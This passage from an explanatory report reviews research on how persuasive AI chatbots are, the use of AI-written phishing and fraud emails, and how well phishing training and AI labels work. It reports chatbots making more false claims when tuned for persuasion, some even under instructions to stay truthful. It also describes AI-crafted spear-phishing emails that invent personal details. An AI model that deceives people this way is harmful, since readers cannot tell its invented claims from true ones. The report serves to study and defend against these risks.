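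The researchers randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight instructions. The plain instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or draw out the person's views before arguing. The instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the plain instruction. The next best instruction beat the plain one by 1.4 points, while moral appeals and drawing out the person's views did worse than the plain instruction.

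Personalisation made the chatbot only slightly more persuasive, adding 0.4 points on average to an effect of 8.5. In some conversations the chatbot had the participant's first rating and their reasons for it, and some versions also used details such as age, education and party. No method added more than one point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had already found no clear difference between messages that GPT-4 tailored to each reader and generic ones.

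Personalisation had a larger effect on the phishing emails in Braunschweig, where it multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. The two results are compatible because personal details help make the sender of a fraudulent request credible. The bus lane campaigner is a real resident and doesn't need that help, and the argument about a closed shop is much the same for everyone on the street.

### Did the claims do the persuading?

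The researchers counted claims by having GPT-4o pick out every checkable statement in the chatbots' messages. It found 466,769 in about 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for 198 messages, and their counts agreed well with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how well the method worked on messages from the other models.

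The researchers then compared the average number of claims under each instruction with the average opinion afterwards. Each additional claim was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points in average opinion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

The link between the number of claims and persuasion is partly correlational. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so we can be confident that the instruction to use facts made the chatbots more persuasive, but they didn't assign the number of claims. A chatbot told to use evidence may also write longer messages or sound more knowledgeable, and one told to draw people out spends part of the conversation asking questions. Eight instructions are too few to separate these effects, and the correlation could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99.

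*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including champion debaters who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. The AI was more persuasive than every human group. It had the advantage of writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

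The team therefore assigned some participants to an AI held to roughly the debaters' length and speed. This AI made 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. It was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI that had beaten them. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100, and their enjoyment fell by about half as much.

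The limit changed the length and speed of the replies as well as the number of claims, so this still doesn't prove that the claims matter. It does make it hard to argue that the AI succeeded through charm or special rhetorical skill. When the researchers analysed words and claims together, claims had the stronger link with persuasion.

The AI was 4.2 points less persuasive when it made 25 fewer claims. That is about 0.17 points per claim, little more than half the earlier estimate. One possible reason is that each additional claim adds less than the one before. The 2026 results fit a curve on which each doubling of the number of claims adds about the same amount of persuasion. If that is right, going from two claims to four helps about as much as going from 20 to 40, so a short email could benefit from just a few more claims.

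Nobody knows why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little persuasion, or a longer list may be more likely to include a point the reader cares about. People may also take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. If so, they are making the same mistake as the Mill Road resident who counts the campaigner's four favourable facts without asking how many other facts exist.

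### More claims and more false ones

In the 2025 experiments, the settings that made chatbots more persuasive usually also made them less accurate, which complicates the argument about accurate emails. The researchers scored claims by much the same automated method as Costello and Pelrine's team, and counted those above 50 out of 100 as accurate. Overall, 81% of claims met that threshold. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

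Changing the models themselves had mixed effects. The researchers trained open models (which anyone can download and modify) on persuasive conversations. They also had a second model choose, from at least 12 possible replies, the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
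| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| Telling an open model to invent information | −0.7, could be chance | −2.5 |

David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). He said a chatbot that has to give many facts will "run out of good ones" and use worse ones.

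The study's evidence mostly supports Rand. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that more inaccurate claims made a chatbot more persuasive. Telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. False claims therefore seem to persuade about as well as true ones, so a writer who deletes them without replacing them should expect the text to be less persuasive.

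Limiting a chatbot to accurate claims may not make it much less persuasive. The March 2025 GPT-4o made just over 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, of which about 16 were accurate. Under the other instructions it made fewer than ten, of which fewer than eight were accurate. The instruction to use facts therefore roughly doubled the number of accurate claims, though it lowered their share. By the two estimates above, removing the nine or ten false claims would reduce the average effect of nearly 12 points by between one and a half and three points. This is a rough calculation, since neither study tested a chatbot limited to accurate claims.

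An AI writing an email is under much less pressure to invent claims. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made roughly one claim every 50 words when it could write freely and one every 30 when it had to be brief. At those rates, a 200-word email would contain four to seven claims. In almost any local dispute, a model with a search engine could find seven true statements for either side.

### Voters in three countries

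A companion study by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* the same day, tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of real candidates. Science News reports that more than 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in late summer 2024, then spent about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for one of them. Among voters who heard the case for the other side, support for it rose by almost four points out of 100 in one party and about 2.3 in the other. The same experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections produced shifts of about ten points.

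These shifts rarely changed how participants planned to vote. They mostly came to feel a little warmer towards a candidate they still opposed. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the chatbots had some effect even when their purpose was obvious.

The researchers had told the chatbots to argue respectfully and with evidence, and politeness and facts were among the tactics they used most. We can't learn much about which tactics worked from how often the chatbots used them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand provide better evidence. The debunking chatbot they tested lost about two-thirds of its effect when it could not use evidence and reasoned argument.

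In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out that the chatbots also made false claims, especially when arguing for right-wing positions. They add that this happened "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". Someone who wants an accurate email can't rely on telling the model to be accurate, and would have to check the draft.

### From a conversation to a single message

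The 2025 experiments included people who read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation.

| Model | Effect of the message | Effect of a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 points | 9.0 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 points | 10.5 points |

A message thus kept about two-thirds of a conversation's effect, somewhat less than the 79% that a tailored message kept in the debunking experiments. The difference between messages and conversations might be even smaller, because *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But its studies were much smaller than Hackenburg's and could more easily have missed a three-point difference.

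Six or seven points is a large effect for 200 words, but a real email would probably have a smaller one, because residents will read it less attentively than people in a paid survey.

AI-written political messages don't seem to be much more persuasive than those written by people. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes three surveys by Robb Willer and colleagues at Stanford, in which people read messages supporting policies such as a carbon tax, gun control and a public smoking ban. The AI's messages changed opinions about as much as the human ones, and neither changed them much. Participants did not know who wrote each message, but they described the AI's messages as logical and factual and the human ones as stronger on stories and personal experience.

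Willer's team measured opinions before and after people read the messages, which matters because people can admire a message without changing their minds. Their paper, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, criticises earlier research for not establishing whether opinions changed. The effects were strongest among people who already supported the policy. That might suit someone campaigning against a bus lane, since residents who already dislike the lane are probably the most likely to write to a councillor.

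The tie in the Stanford surveys fits the 2026 result, in which the AI lost its lead over the best debaters once it had to write as briefly as they did. Email imposes a similar limit on all writers. Larger models may not change this much. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) compared messages from 24 models and found that persuasiveness rose less and less as size increased, though the largest models it tested, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are long out of date. AI's main benefit to the writer of a one-sided email is therefore likely to be cheaper research and writing.

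### How long the effects lasted

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments kept between 36% and 42% of the original change. The 2026 team contacted people again after five to ten months. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to nearly nothing.

All these figures are for conversations, and the effect of a single message may fade faster. But fading matters little if the decision is soon. The council votes on Mill Road on Thursday, so the campaigner needs the effect to last only a few days.

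The 2026 team also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7p and talking to the AI raised them by about 21p. When the researchers offered another £1 more than four months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on donations. The donations were tiny and went to a real charity, so they are poor evidence of how people would respond to a request for a large payment.

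### A good sign or a danger?

*Language models are persuasive*, a newsletter essay Stafford wrote the week after the 2025 studies came out, calls the results good news for human rationality, because evidence and arguments persuaded people more than the tricks psychologists had recommended. Stafford also expects lying to backfire, because people will stop trusting models that prove unreliable. Stafford sees no special reason to fear models as long as they have to use the same facts as politicians and spin doctors.

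Political scientist Lisa Argyle, who led the study of interactive messages, calls persuasive but politically biased fabrications "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance" in a commentary quoted by Science News.

Stafford is right that a public that responds to evidence is better than one that responds to flattery. But the correction Stafford expects depends on people noticing when they have been misled, and the 2026 experiments suggest they seldom do at the time. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

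Checking every claim in a conversation would take too long. At two minutes per claim, the 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation would take 50 minutes. The few claims in an email are easier to check, but Stafford's argument is about lies, and checking the bus lane email would find no lies.

Hearing from the other side would help more. Stafford points out that people who are persuaded in one direction will probably also meet persuasion in the other, especially during an election. This is reasonable to expect in a presidential race, which has two well-funded campaigns. It may not hold in a dispute over one street, where the shopkeepers who lost customers may be organised while the passengers whose bus now runs on time are not. Cheap AI could help the passengers reply, but only if they decide to write.

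People can also discount a source they consider partisan. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans whose views on an economic question differed from the consensus among academic economists. ChatGPT argued for the consensus view, under instructions to stay truthful. It was less persuasive when the researchers had first warned people that its training data leaned towards the opposing party. Costello's debunking chatbot was not detectably less persuasive when participants knew that it would try to change their minds, so it may matter more whose side people think a source is on than whether it is trying to persuade them. The warning in the ChatGPT experiment made people less willing to accept what most economists believe, rather than protecting them from being misled.

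## What is known about AI-written emails in actual fraud and influence campaigns

If the argument is right about how cheap and effective accurate, personalised emails are, criminals should already be sending them to ordinary people. Crime statistics give little idea of how often this happens. Police, security firms and AI companies count complaints, data breaches and banned accounts, but they rarely know whether AI wrote an email, and their totals don't separate accurate emails from crude ones.

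### Complaints to the FBI

Americans can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which in 2025 began counting complaints that mention AI. The figures below come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Business email compromise is fraud in which someone takes over or imitates a business contact's account to divert a payment.

| Type of complaint | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | Share | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
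|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | $10 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million |

The label means only that the complaint refers to AI. Someone who heard a cloned voice on the phone may well mention it, but someone who paid a fake invoice after reading a well-written email has no reason to think of AI. The phishing category also includes text messages and calls. The FBI's breakdown by crime type covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints, so some AI-written emails could be among the rest. The figures of 803 and 135 therefore don't reliably show how many AI-written emails people reported, let alone received.

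The FBI points out that investment fraud cost victims more than $8 billion in total, and takes the gap between that and $632 million as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That may be true, but the same gap would exist if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI.

The average reported loss from business email compromise is about $224,000 in complaints that mention AI, compared with $123,000 in all complaints. Only 135 complaints mention AI, so a few very large losses could account for the difference. A business that has lost a lot of money is also more likely to investigate how it happened, and so to find out that AI was used.

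Victims notice missing money even if they never suspect AI, so trends in complaints over time may be more informative than the AI label. Among people aged 60 and over, complaints of business email compromise rose 38% between 2024 and 2025, almost exactly as much as the group's total complaints. Their phishing complaints more than doubled, from 23,252 to 48,064. But they had already risen eightfold the year before, a jump so steep that it may partly reflect changes in how people file complaints or how the FBI sorts them.

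### Data breaches and banned accounts

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 data breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Phishing was the first step in 16% of the breaches not caused by mistakes or misuse by insiders, the same share as the year before.

Verizon compared this with information from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, about 793 users it had banned for malicious cyber activity. Phishing made up 44% of the break-in techniques these users had sought help with. Since phishing's share of breaches has barely changed, Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations.

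Phishing breaches could have grown considerably in number even though their share stayed at 16%. Over the same period, the share of breaches that began with software flaws rose from 20% to 31%. Suppose there had been 100 breaches the year before, 16 through phishing and 20 through software flaws. If only the software-flaw breaches had increased, they would have had to reach 36 to make up 31% of the new total of 116, and phishing's share would have fallen below 14%. Verizon's raw counts don't show whether phishing grew, because the company also collected data from more contributors than before.

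Verizon's figures leave out fraud against individuals, and Verizon acknowledges that AI could have made such fraud more successful without affecting them. This is a serious gap, because Hazell expected cheap research on targets to matter most for people who had never been worth an attacker's time.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these users, 560 wanted help with malicious software. Phishing became 8.6% less common between the first and second halves of the year, while some techniques used inside a network became more common.

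These figures count what people asked Claude for, so they don't show how many emails anyone sent or how many people were deceived by them. The sample probably includes few people who only wanted text, since 80% of the users misused Claude Code, a programming tool. Someone planning a fraud who asks for a polite enquiry about a flat also looks like any other customer. Anthropic can't see what people do with open models on their own computers either, and Czybik and colleagues used such a model to write their phishing emails in Braunschweig.

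### AI-written spam

Barracuda, an email security company, worked with university researchers to examine malicious emails it had detected. They had no certain way to tell which ones AI had written, so they used software that estimates this from the wording. They ran the software on emails from before ChatGPT's release to learn how often it wrongly flagged human writing.

The best-known result is the headline of TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the AI-written emails were typically more formal and had fewer grammatical errors. Some seemed to be reworded versions of the same message. The study's lead author, Wei Hao, told TechRepublic that attackers were mainly using AI to get past spam filters and reduce mistakes.

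This supports the claim that text generators remove visible faults, but correcting the grammar in a bulk advertisement is very different from researching each recipient. Barracuda also says the use of AI in more advanced attacks is at an earlier stage. Its estimate for those attacks could be too low, because the company can only count emails it recognised as malicious.

### Thirty enquiries to estate agents

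In October 2026, Proofpoint, another email security company, described a campaign that looks much more like the email to Dana. According to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026), one attacker wrote to more than 30 estate agents at the same company. Each email came from a different account, was about a different property and used different wording. The attacker asked ordinary questions, such as whether a property was still open for inspection, and ended every exchange by asking the agent to join a video meeting. In one case, the invitation came 13 minutes after an enquiry sent at 2:58 a.m., and its link led to an unrelated site.

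The true information came from property listings, which agents publish so that strangers will contact them. An agent could confirm that the property existed and was for sale, and the question contained no other facts to check. The sender was pretending to be interested in the property, but nobody could tell that from the first email.

Proofpoint's evidence that AI wrote the emails is their number and variety. But a person could also have written them. At the speed of the researcher who wrote emails by hand in Braunschweig, 30 would take three and a half hours. It is also unclear whether any of the agents followed the link or lost money. The campaign shows that someone is sending tailored, plausible emails to people in ordinary jobs, as one would expect from the argument, but it provides little evidence of how common or successful such emails are.

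The Hacker News cites as further evidence the FBI's figures of more than 22,000 complaints involving AI and 24,768 complaints of business email compromise. Only 135 complaints are known to involve both.

### How reported phishing compares with AI-written phishing

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) compares real phishing emails with ones that AI wrote for the study. The 6,000 real emails came from eCrimeX, a database of reported phishing, and were reported from September 2023 onwards. Five language models, all now superseded, wrote another 17,916 emails based on the public posts of 200 Instagram users, and the researchers did not send any of these.

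Language models classified 3,937 of the real emails as spear phishing. Panels of three models then judged whether each of these emails and each AI-written email had certain qualities.

| Quality | Reported emails | AI-written emails (lowest to highest model) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 8.6% | 75.3–92.4% |
| Credible sender | 15.4% | 57.3–87.7% |
| Persuasive | 32.7% | 78.5–99.7% |
| Natural language | 51.0% | almost 100% |
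| Specific request | 64.4% | 79.2–94.2% |

The 8.6% figure is odd because the researchers had defined spear phishing as targeted and personalised. If more than nine in ten emails in that group weren't personalised, many were probably ordinary phishing. About 340 emails were personalised, which is less than 6% of the original 6,000.

The comparison also favours the AI. The researchers told the models to write nothing if they couldn't find enough to work with, so the AI-written sample leaves out the hardest cases. The judges could see the Instagram posts behind each AI-written email but knew nothing about the people who had received the reported ones, so they may have missed details that only the recipient would recognise. The researchers also acknowledge that AI may have helped write some of the reported emails.

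Personalised emails are not necessarily accurate either. The AI-written emails contained between 17 and 50 names of people, places, organisations and similar things, but only one or two details came from the user's posts. The models had made up most of the others. Such an email may seem personal to a stranger, but the recipient could find many errors in it.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues also asked 70 people to rate how suspicious emails seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI-written phishing emails averaged 2.75 and the reported ones 4.44. Each participant rated two genuine emails as well, a comparison that the phishing trials lacked. Those who saw the AI-written emails rated them slightly less suspicious than the genuine ones, which averaged 3.11.

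There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The genuine emails came from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and may have seemed strange to people reading them more than 20 years later. The researchers had removed the links, and none of the emails was addressed to the person judging it, so the judges lacked knowledge that a real recipient might have. Dana, for example, would know that Tom never sends drawings by link.

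### Emails that nobody reports

A database of reported phishing includes only emails that someone recognised as phishing. If people report personalised phishing less often than other phishing, it will look rarer in the database than it is. The table shows how common personalised phishing would have to be to make up 8.6% of reports.

| How likely people are to report personalised phishing, relative to other phishing | Personalised share of all phishing |
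|---|---|
| Equally likely | 9% |
| About two-thirds as likely | 13% |
| A quarter as likely | 27% |
| A tenth as likely | 48% |
| A fiftieth as likely | 82% |

In the survey by Francia, Hansen and colleagues, participants would have reported the most detailed emails about two-thirds as often as the least detailed, which corresponds to the second row. But they knew every email was phishing. In a real inbox, someone who believes an email has no reason to report it, so the true ratio could be much lower. Some victims do report an email after losing money, which would raise the ratio. Without knowing the ratio, we can't tell from the 8.6% whether personalised phishing is uncommon or makes up half of all phishing.

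### Rare, or common and unnoticed?

One explanation for the thin evidence is that criminals seldom send accurate, AI-written emails because crude ones make enough money. Personalising a million emails at three cents each would cost $30,000, and in Braunschweig personalisation less than doubled the click rate among comparable recipients. A criminal who can send bulk email for almost nothing might do better to send another million crude messages, if spam filters let them through.

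Crude phishing seems to pay much less per victim than business email compromise. In complaints to the FBI, the average loss was about $1,100 for phishing and $123,000 for business email compromise. A criminal who has broken into a supplier's mailbox can read the real invoices and see when payment is due, without using AI. Fraudulent requests that contain accurate details may therefore be common even if AI writes few of them.

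The other explanation is that accurate AI-written emails are already common but go unnoticed. Filters have trouble matching messages that are all different, and recipients may blame a loss on an ordinary mistake. But a large wave of successful fraud should increase losses whether or not anyone suspects AI. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025, to $20.9 billion, though much of that was from investment fraud that began on social media or messaging apps. If the emails are common but mostly fail, they would hardly affect losses.

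Better data could help decide between these explanations. Banks or insurers could randomly sample confirmed payment frauds and recover the email that started each one. If most of those emails were accurate and personalised but few reported emails were, that would be strong evidence that people are missing such emails. An organisation could also sample the emails that reach its staff and ask the supposed senders whether they wrote them, which would catch fraudulent requests that nobody had doubted.

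Researchers could also publish web pages for invented employees, each with a made-up project that appears nowhere else. An unexpected email that mentioned the project would show that someone was collecting facts from such pages. None of these methods would prove that AI wrote an email. To prove that, investigators would need the criminals' own files, or an AI company's records matched to messages people received.

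The figures also would not reflect any surge in 2026, because Verizon's data end in October 2025 and the FBI's end in December 2025.

### One-sided arguments sent by email

Choosing favourable facts about a bus lane isn't a crime, so nobody would report the campaigner's email to the FBI. Verizon wouldn't count it as a breach either, because the campaigner hasn't broken into anything.

Such messages are more likely to appear in influence campaigns. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, describe accounts linked to a China-based operation that used AI to write polarising social media posts for both sides of the political spectrum. The bus lane email differs from these posts because its author wants residents to reach one particular conclusion. Hinds and colleagues give no example of an email campaign and don't report whether the posts changed anyone's opinion.

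None of these sources contains a measured case of an AI-written one-sided argument sent by email. This is only weak evidence that such emails are rare, because most of the sources were designed to count crimes and breaches. A campaign could measure the effect of such an email by sending it to a random half of its mailing list and then surveying the whole list. The Mill Road campaigner might want to know how many recipients wrote to their councillor, but would have little reason to ask how many now wrongly believed that the street was losing shops.

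## Training, warnings and general suspicion

Employers usually respond to phishing by training staff to recognise it. Staff take an online course once a year and receive simulated phishing emails in between. Anyone who clicks on one sees a page of advice. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested both methods at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare organisation. They presented the results at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2025.

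### A trial with 19,789 healthcare staff

Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different emails. It randomly divided the staff into five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, people who clicked saw either a static page of tips or an interactive exercise. Both came in a generic version and in a version about the email the person had just clicked on. The fifth group, the control, saw only an error message.

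The annual course made no significant difference. Staff who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year. Everyone had to take the course, so there was no untrained group, and this comparison could have missed a lasting benefit shared by all staff. Such a benefit seems unlikely, because in earlier studies people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their starting level within four to five months.

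The advice pages helped slightly. Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the training groups, a gap of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. That is about one click in eight avoided. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* puts the reduction at 2%, which readers could take to mean that 100 clicks became 98. After adjusting for factors such as which emails people received, Ho and colleagues estimated that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%. At the control group's click rate, that would be a drop of about one percentage point.

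The choice of email mattered much more than the training.

| Subject of the simulated email | Control group | Average of the training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

By the end of the eight months, 56% of the staff had clicked at least once.

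Only people who clicked saw any advice, which is one reason for the small effect. About one in ten clicked in the first month, so most members of the training groups began the trial with no more training than the control group. The 1.7 points therefore measure the benefit of running such a programme, and reading the advice could help an individual more. But more than half of visits to the advice pages ended within ten seconds, and more than three-quarters within a minute. People completed the training in only 24% of visits. They were no more likely to complete it the first time they saw it, so boredom with repeated training doesn't explain the low completion rate.

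The randomized comparison gives little reason to prefer either the interactive exercise or the static page, since the average click rates in the four training groups ranged only from 11.9% to 12.2%. People who completed an interactive exercise did have 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who opened one without finishing it, whereas the odds of clicking rose by 18.5% with each additional static page a person completed. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the exercise taught people something, because if careful people were just more likely to finish their training, those who finished the static page should have done better too. However, finishing the exercise meant answering every question, while finishing the static page took one click, so the people who finished the exercise may still have been more careful to begin with.

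Other workplace studies have been similarly discouraging. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied about 4,000 people at an American financial technology firm and concluded that the training was ineffective. Ho and colleagues also describe a 2024 study in which training worked no better than emails warning staff of consequences if they failed another test. Much of training's effect may come from reminding people that phishing exists.

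### What carries over to accurate emails

The emails at UC San Diego Health were written from templates and contained no researched facts about the recipient. We therefore can't infer from the trial how much training would help Dana with the email supposedly from Tom.

People would probably be just as quick to close the advice page after clicking on a personalised email. The advice may also help less, because the tailored static page showed people the email they had clicked on with its warning signs in red, and an accurate, well-written email has fewer signs to highlight.

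The vacation email also shows that an attacker can succeed without personal facts. Nearly a third of its recipients clicked on it, presumably because most employees care about their time off. According to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*, two of the trial's researchers, Christian Dameff and Ariana Mirian, told a security conference that attackers can use language models to produce highly effective emails instantly. The trial did not test this, but it doesn't seem hard for a model to choose a topic that interests everyone in an organisation.

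The trial provides less evidence about training with different content. Francia and colleagues recommend teaching staff that personal details don't prove a message is legitimate. Someone who learned this would no longer assume that only insiders could know a coworker's name, and wouldn't need to spot a fault in the text to be suspicious. The team did not test whether people can learn this or act on it when busy.

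### Passwords and reports instead of clicks

Proofpoint, which supplied the advice pages and the simulated emails, called the trial's results "not only unsurprising but also predictable" given research on learning. Other companies that sell training object to judging it by clicks, and would rather count how many people give away a password and how many report the email.

The objection is reasonable, because the attacker usually gains nothing if Dana opens the link but stops at the password page. If Dana also reports the email, the firm can warn others. Ho and colleagues measured only clicks, and they acknowledge that the results might differ for entering passwords or reporting emails.

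Pistachio's recent analysis, *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, covers both. The company sells phishing simulations, so it has an interest in showing that long programmes work even when clicks go up. It sent 2.47 million simulated attacks in the year to May 2026, but its findings come from the 648 organisations with complete records, which had 123,692 users.

*Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that clicks fell by 27% and password leaks by 41% between the sixth and twelfth months of a programme. Pistachio emphasises that by the twelfth month users reported 1.8 times as many emails as they clicked on, up from 1.3 times in the third month. But reports also fell by 19% after the sixth month, so from then on the ratio improved only because clicks fell faster.

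Even the fall in password leaks is weak evidence that the training worked. Pistachio had no untrained group, and the people at each stage were not all the same. It also chose the sixth month, when clicks peaked, as its starting point. Users received an average of 2.8 simulations at twelve months, a fifth fewer than the 3.5 at six months. If the percentages refer to clicks and reports per person, receiving fewer emails would explain the whole fall in reports and most of the fall in clicks.

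KnowBe4, which supplied the annual course at UC San Diego Health, makes a bolder claim based on 67.7 million simulations. *Research finds training can produce huge reductions in phishing success* describes its method, which compares the failure rate before training (33.1%) with the rates after 90 days and after a year or more. Such a comparison depends heavily on which emails are sent when. If UC San Diego Health had sent the vacation email first and the Outlook email last, its click rate would have fallen from about 31% to 2% even if no one had learned anything.

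Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, looked more closely at what the advice should contain. They analysed 17 simulated campaigns in which a university tested 19,341 of its staff between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on about 12.5% of the emails. In the campaigns that tracked passwords, they submitted one in response to about 3% of the emails.

Staff who clicked on one email, and so saw the advice, became between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next. This is compatible with the small benefit at UC San Diego Health, because everyone in that comparison had the same chance to click and only the page afterwards differed. The increase largely disappeared when the advice dealt with emotions or mental shortcuts, or explicitly asked people to report phishing. The increase was slightly larger when the page marked the warning signs in the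 email. Each campaign used a different email as well as a different page, so the emails could explain some of this variation. If the result holds, though, employers should spend less time teaching staff to find faults and more time telling them what to do, which would suit accurate emails because they have few faults to find.

Reporting also has limits when a model writes each email individually. Pogorelec points out that one report lets a security team remove similar messages from other inboxes. But if each email has a different story, the team may not recognise the others unless they share something like a link or a sending address. Staff who fear punishment are also unlikely to report attacks quickly, if at all, according to CREST's *Phishing your staff*.

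### Practice with personalised examples

Francia and colleagues suggest comparing generic training with training based on each employee's role and usual communication channels. AI could write the examples cheaply, although someone would have to check that they weren't unsafe or too invasive.

*Improving Phishing Resilience with AI-Generated Training* (Greco, Desolda and colleagues, 2025) reports two controlled studies with 480 people in total. AI-written training improved their test results, and longer training helped slightly more. Tailoring the material to people's psychological profiles gave no measurable advantage over good generic material. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) describes a small evaluation of CyberGLA, a system that gives students customised scenarios. The students preferred these scenarios and scored higher on quizzes than the comparison groups.

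Neither result shows that practice with personalised phishing would protect people at work. A psychological profile is very different from the name of a real coworker, and someone taking a quiz knows to look for phishing. The tailored pages at UC San Diego Health did no better than the generic ones, but the emails they explained were generic. A better test would give some employees practice with emails about their own projects and others generic practice, then send both groups unannounced personalised emails months later.

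### Labelling emails that AI has edited

A label can warn people while they are reading. In *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, Karabelnicoff and Madsen had full-time professionals read email exchanges in which one employee of an imaginary marketing agency advised another. For about half the participants, the emails ended with the words "(Edited by ChatGPT)". People had written all the emails, so only the label differed. They recruited 308 participants and analysed the answers of 232, after excluding those who gave incomplete answers, failed attention checks or began with complete certainty.

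Participants rated how likely the employee was to follow the advice, from 0 to 100, before and after reading each exchange. The label made the advice about seven points less persuasive. A reliable sender made it about 21 points more persuasive than an unreliable one, and a strong argument made it about 19 points more persuasive than a weak one. The label did not detectably change the effect of the sender's reliability or the argument's strength. Participants were predicting someone else's decision, so these figures may not match how much an email would change their own beliefs.

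The result suggests that the label made people discount good and bad advice by about the same amount. If it had made them more discerning, they should have discounted weak arguments more than strong ones. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025), a study of debates, reports a more encouraging result: people who knew or suspected that AI was involved were more critical of the arguments. But this is useful only if they were critical mainly of the bad arguments.

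Karabelnicoff and Madsen classed arguments as strong if they used evidence such as statistics and weak if they relied on personal opinion. By that standard the bus lane email is strong, because it cites closed shops and falling takings. A label would not take away that evidence, which is the email's main advantage.

The label shows which tool the writer used, but honest and dishonest writers can use the same tool. Suppose an office receives 900 honest emails and 100 fraudulent ones. Half the honest emails are written with ChatGPT and labelled, while none of the fraudulent ones are labelled. All 450 labelled emails are then honest, and 100 of the 550 unlabelled ones, or 18%, are fraudulent. Staff who trusted labelled emails less would be suspicious of the wrong ones. A label would not help the residents of Mill Road either, because a campaigner who wrote every word by hand could still leave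 out the six new shops.

### Distrusting whatever is persuasive

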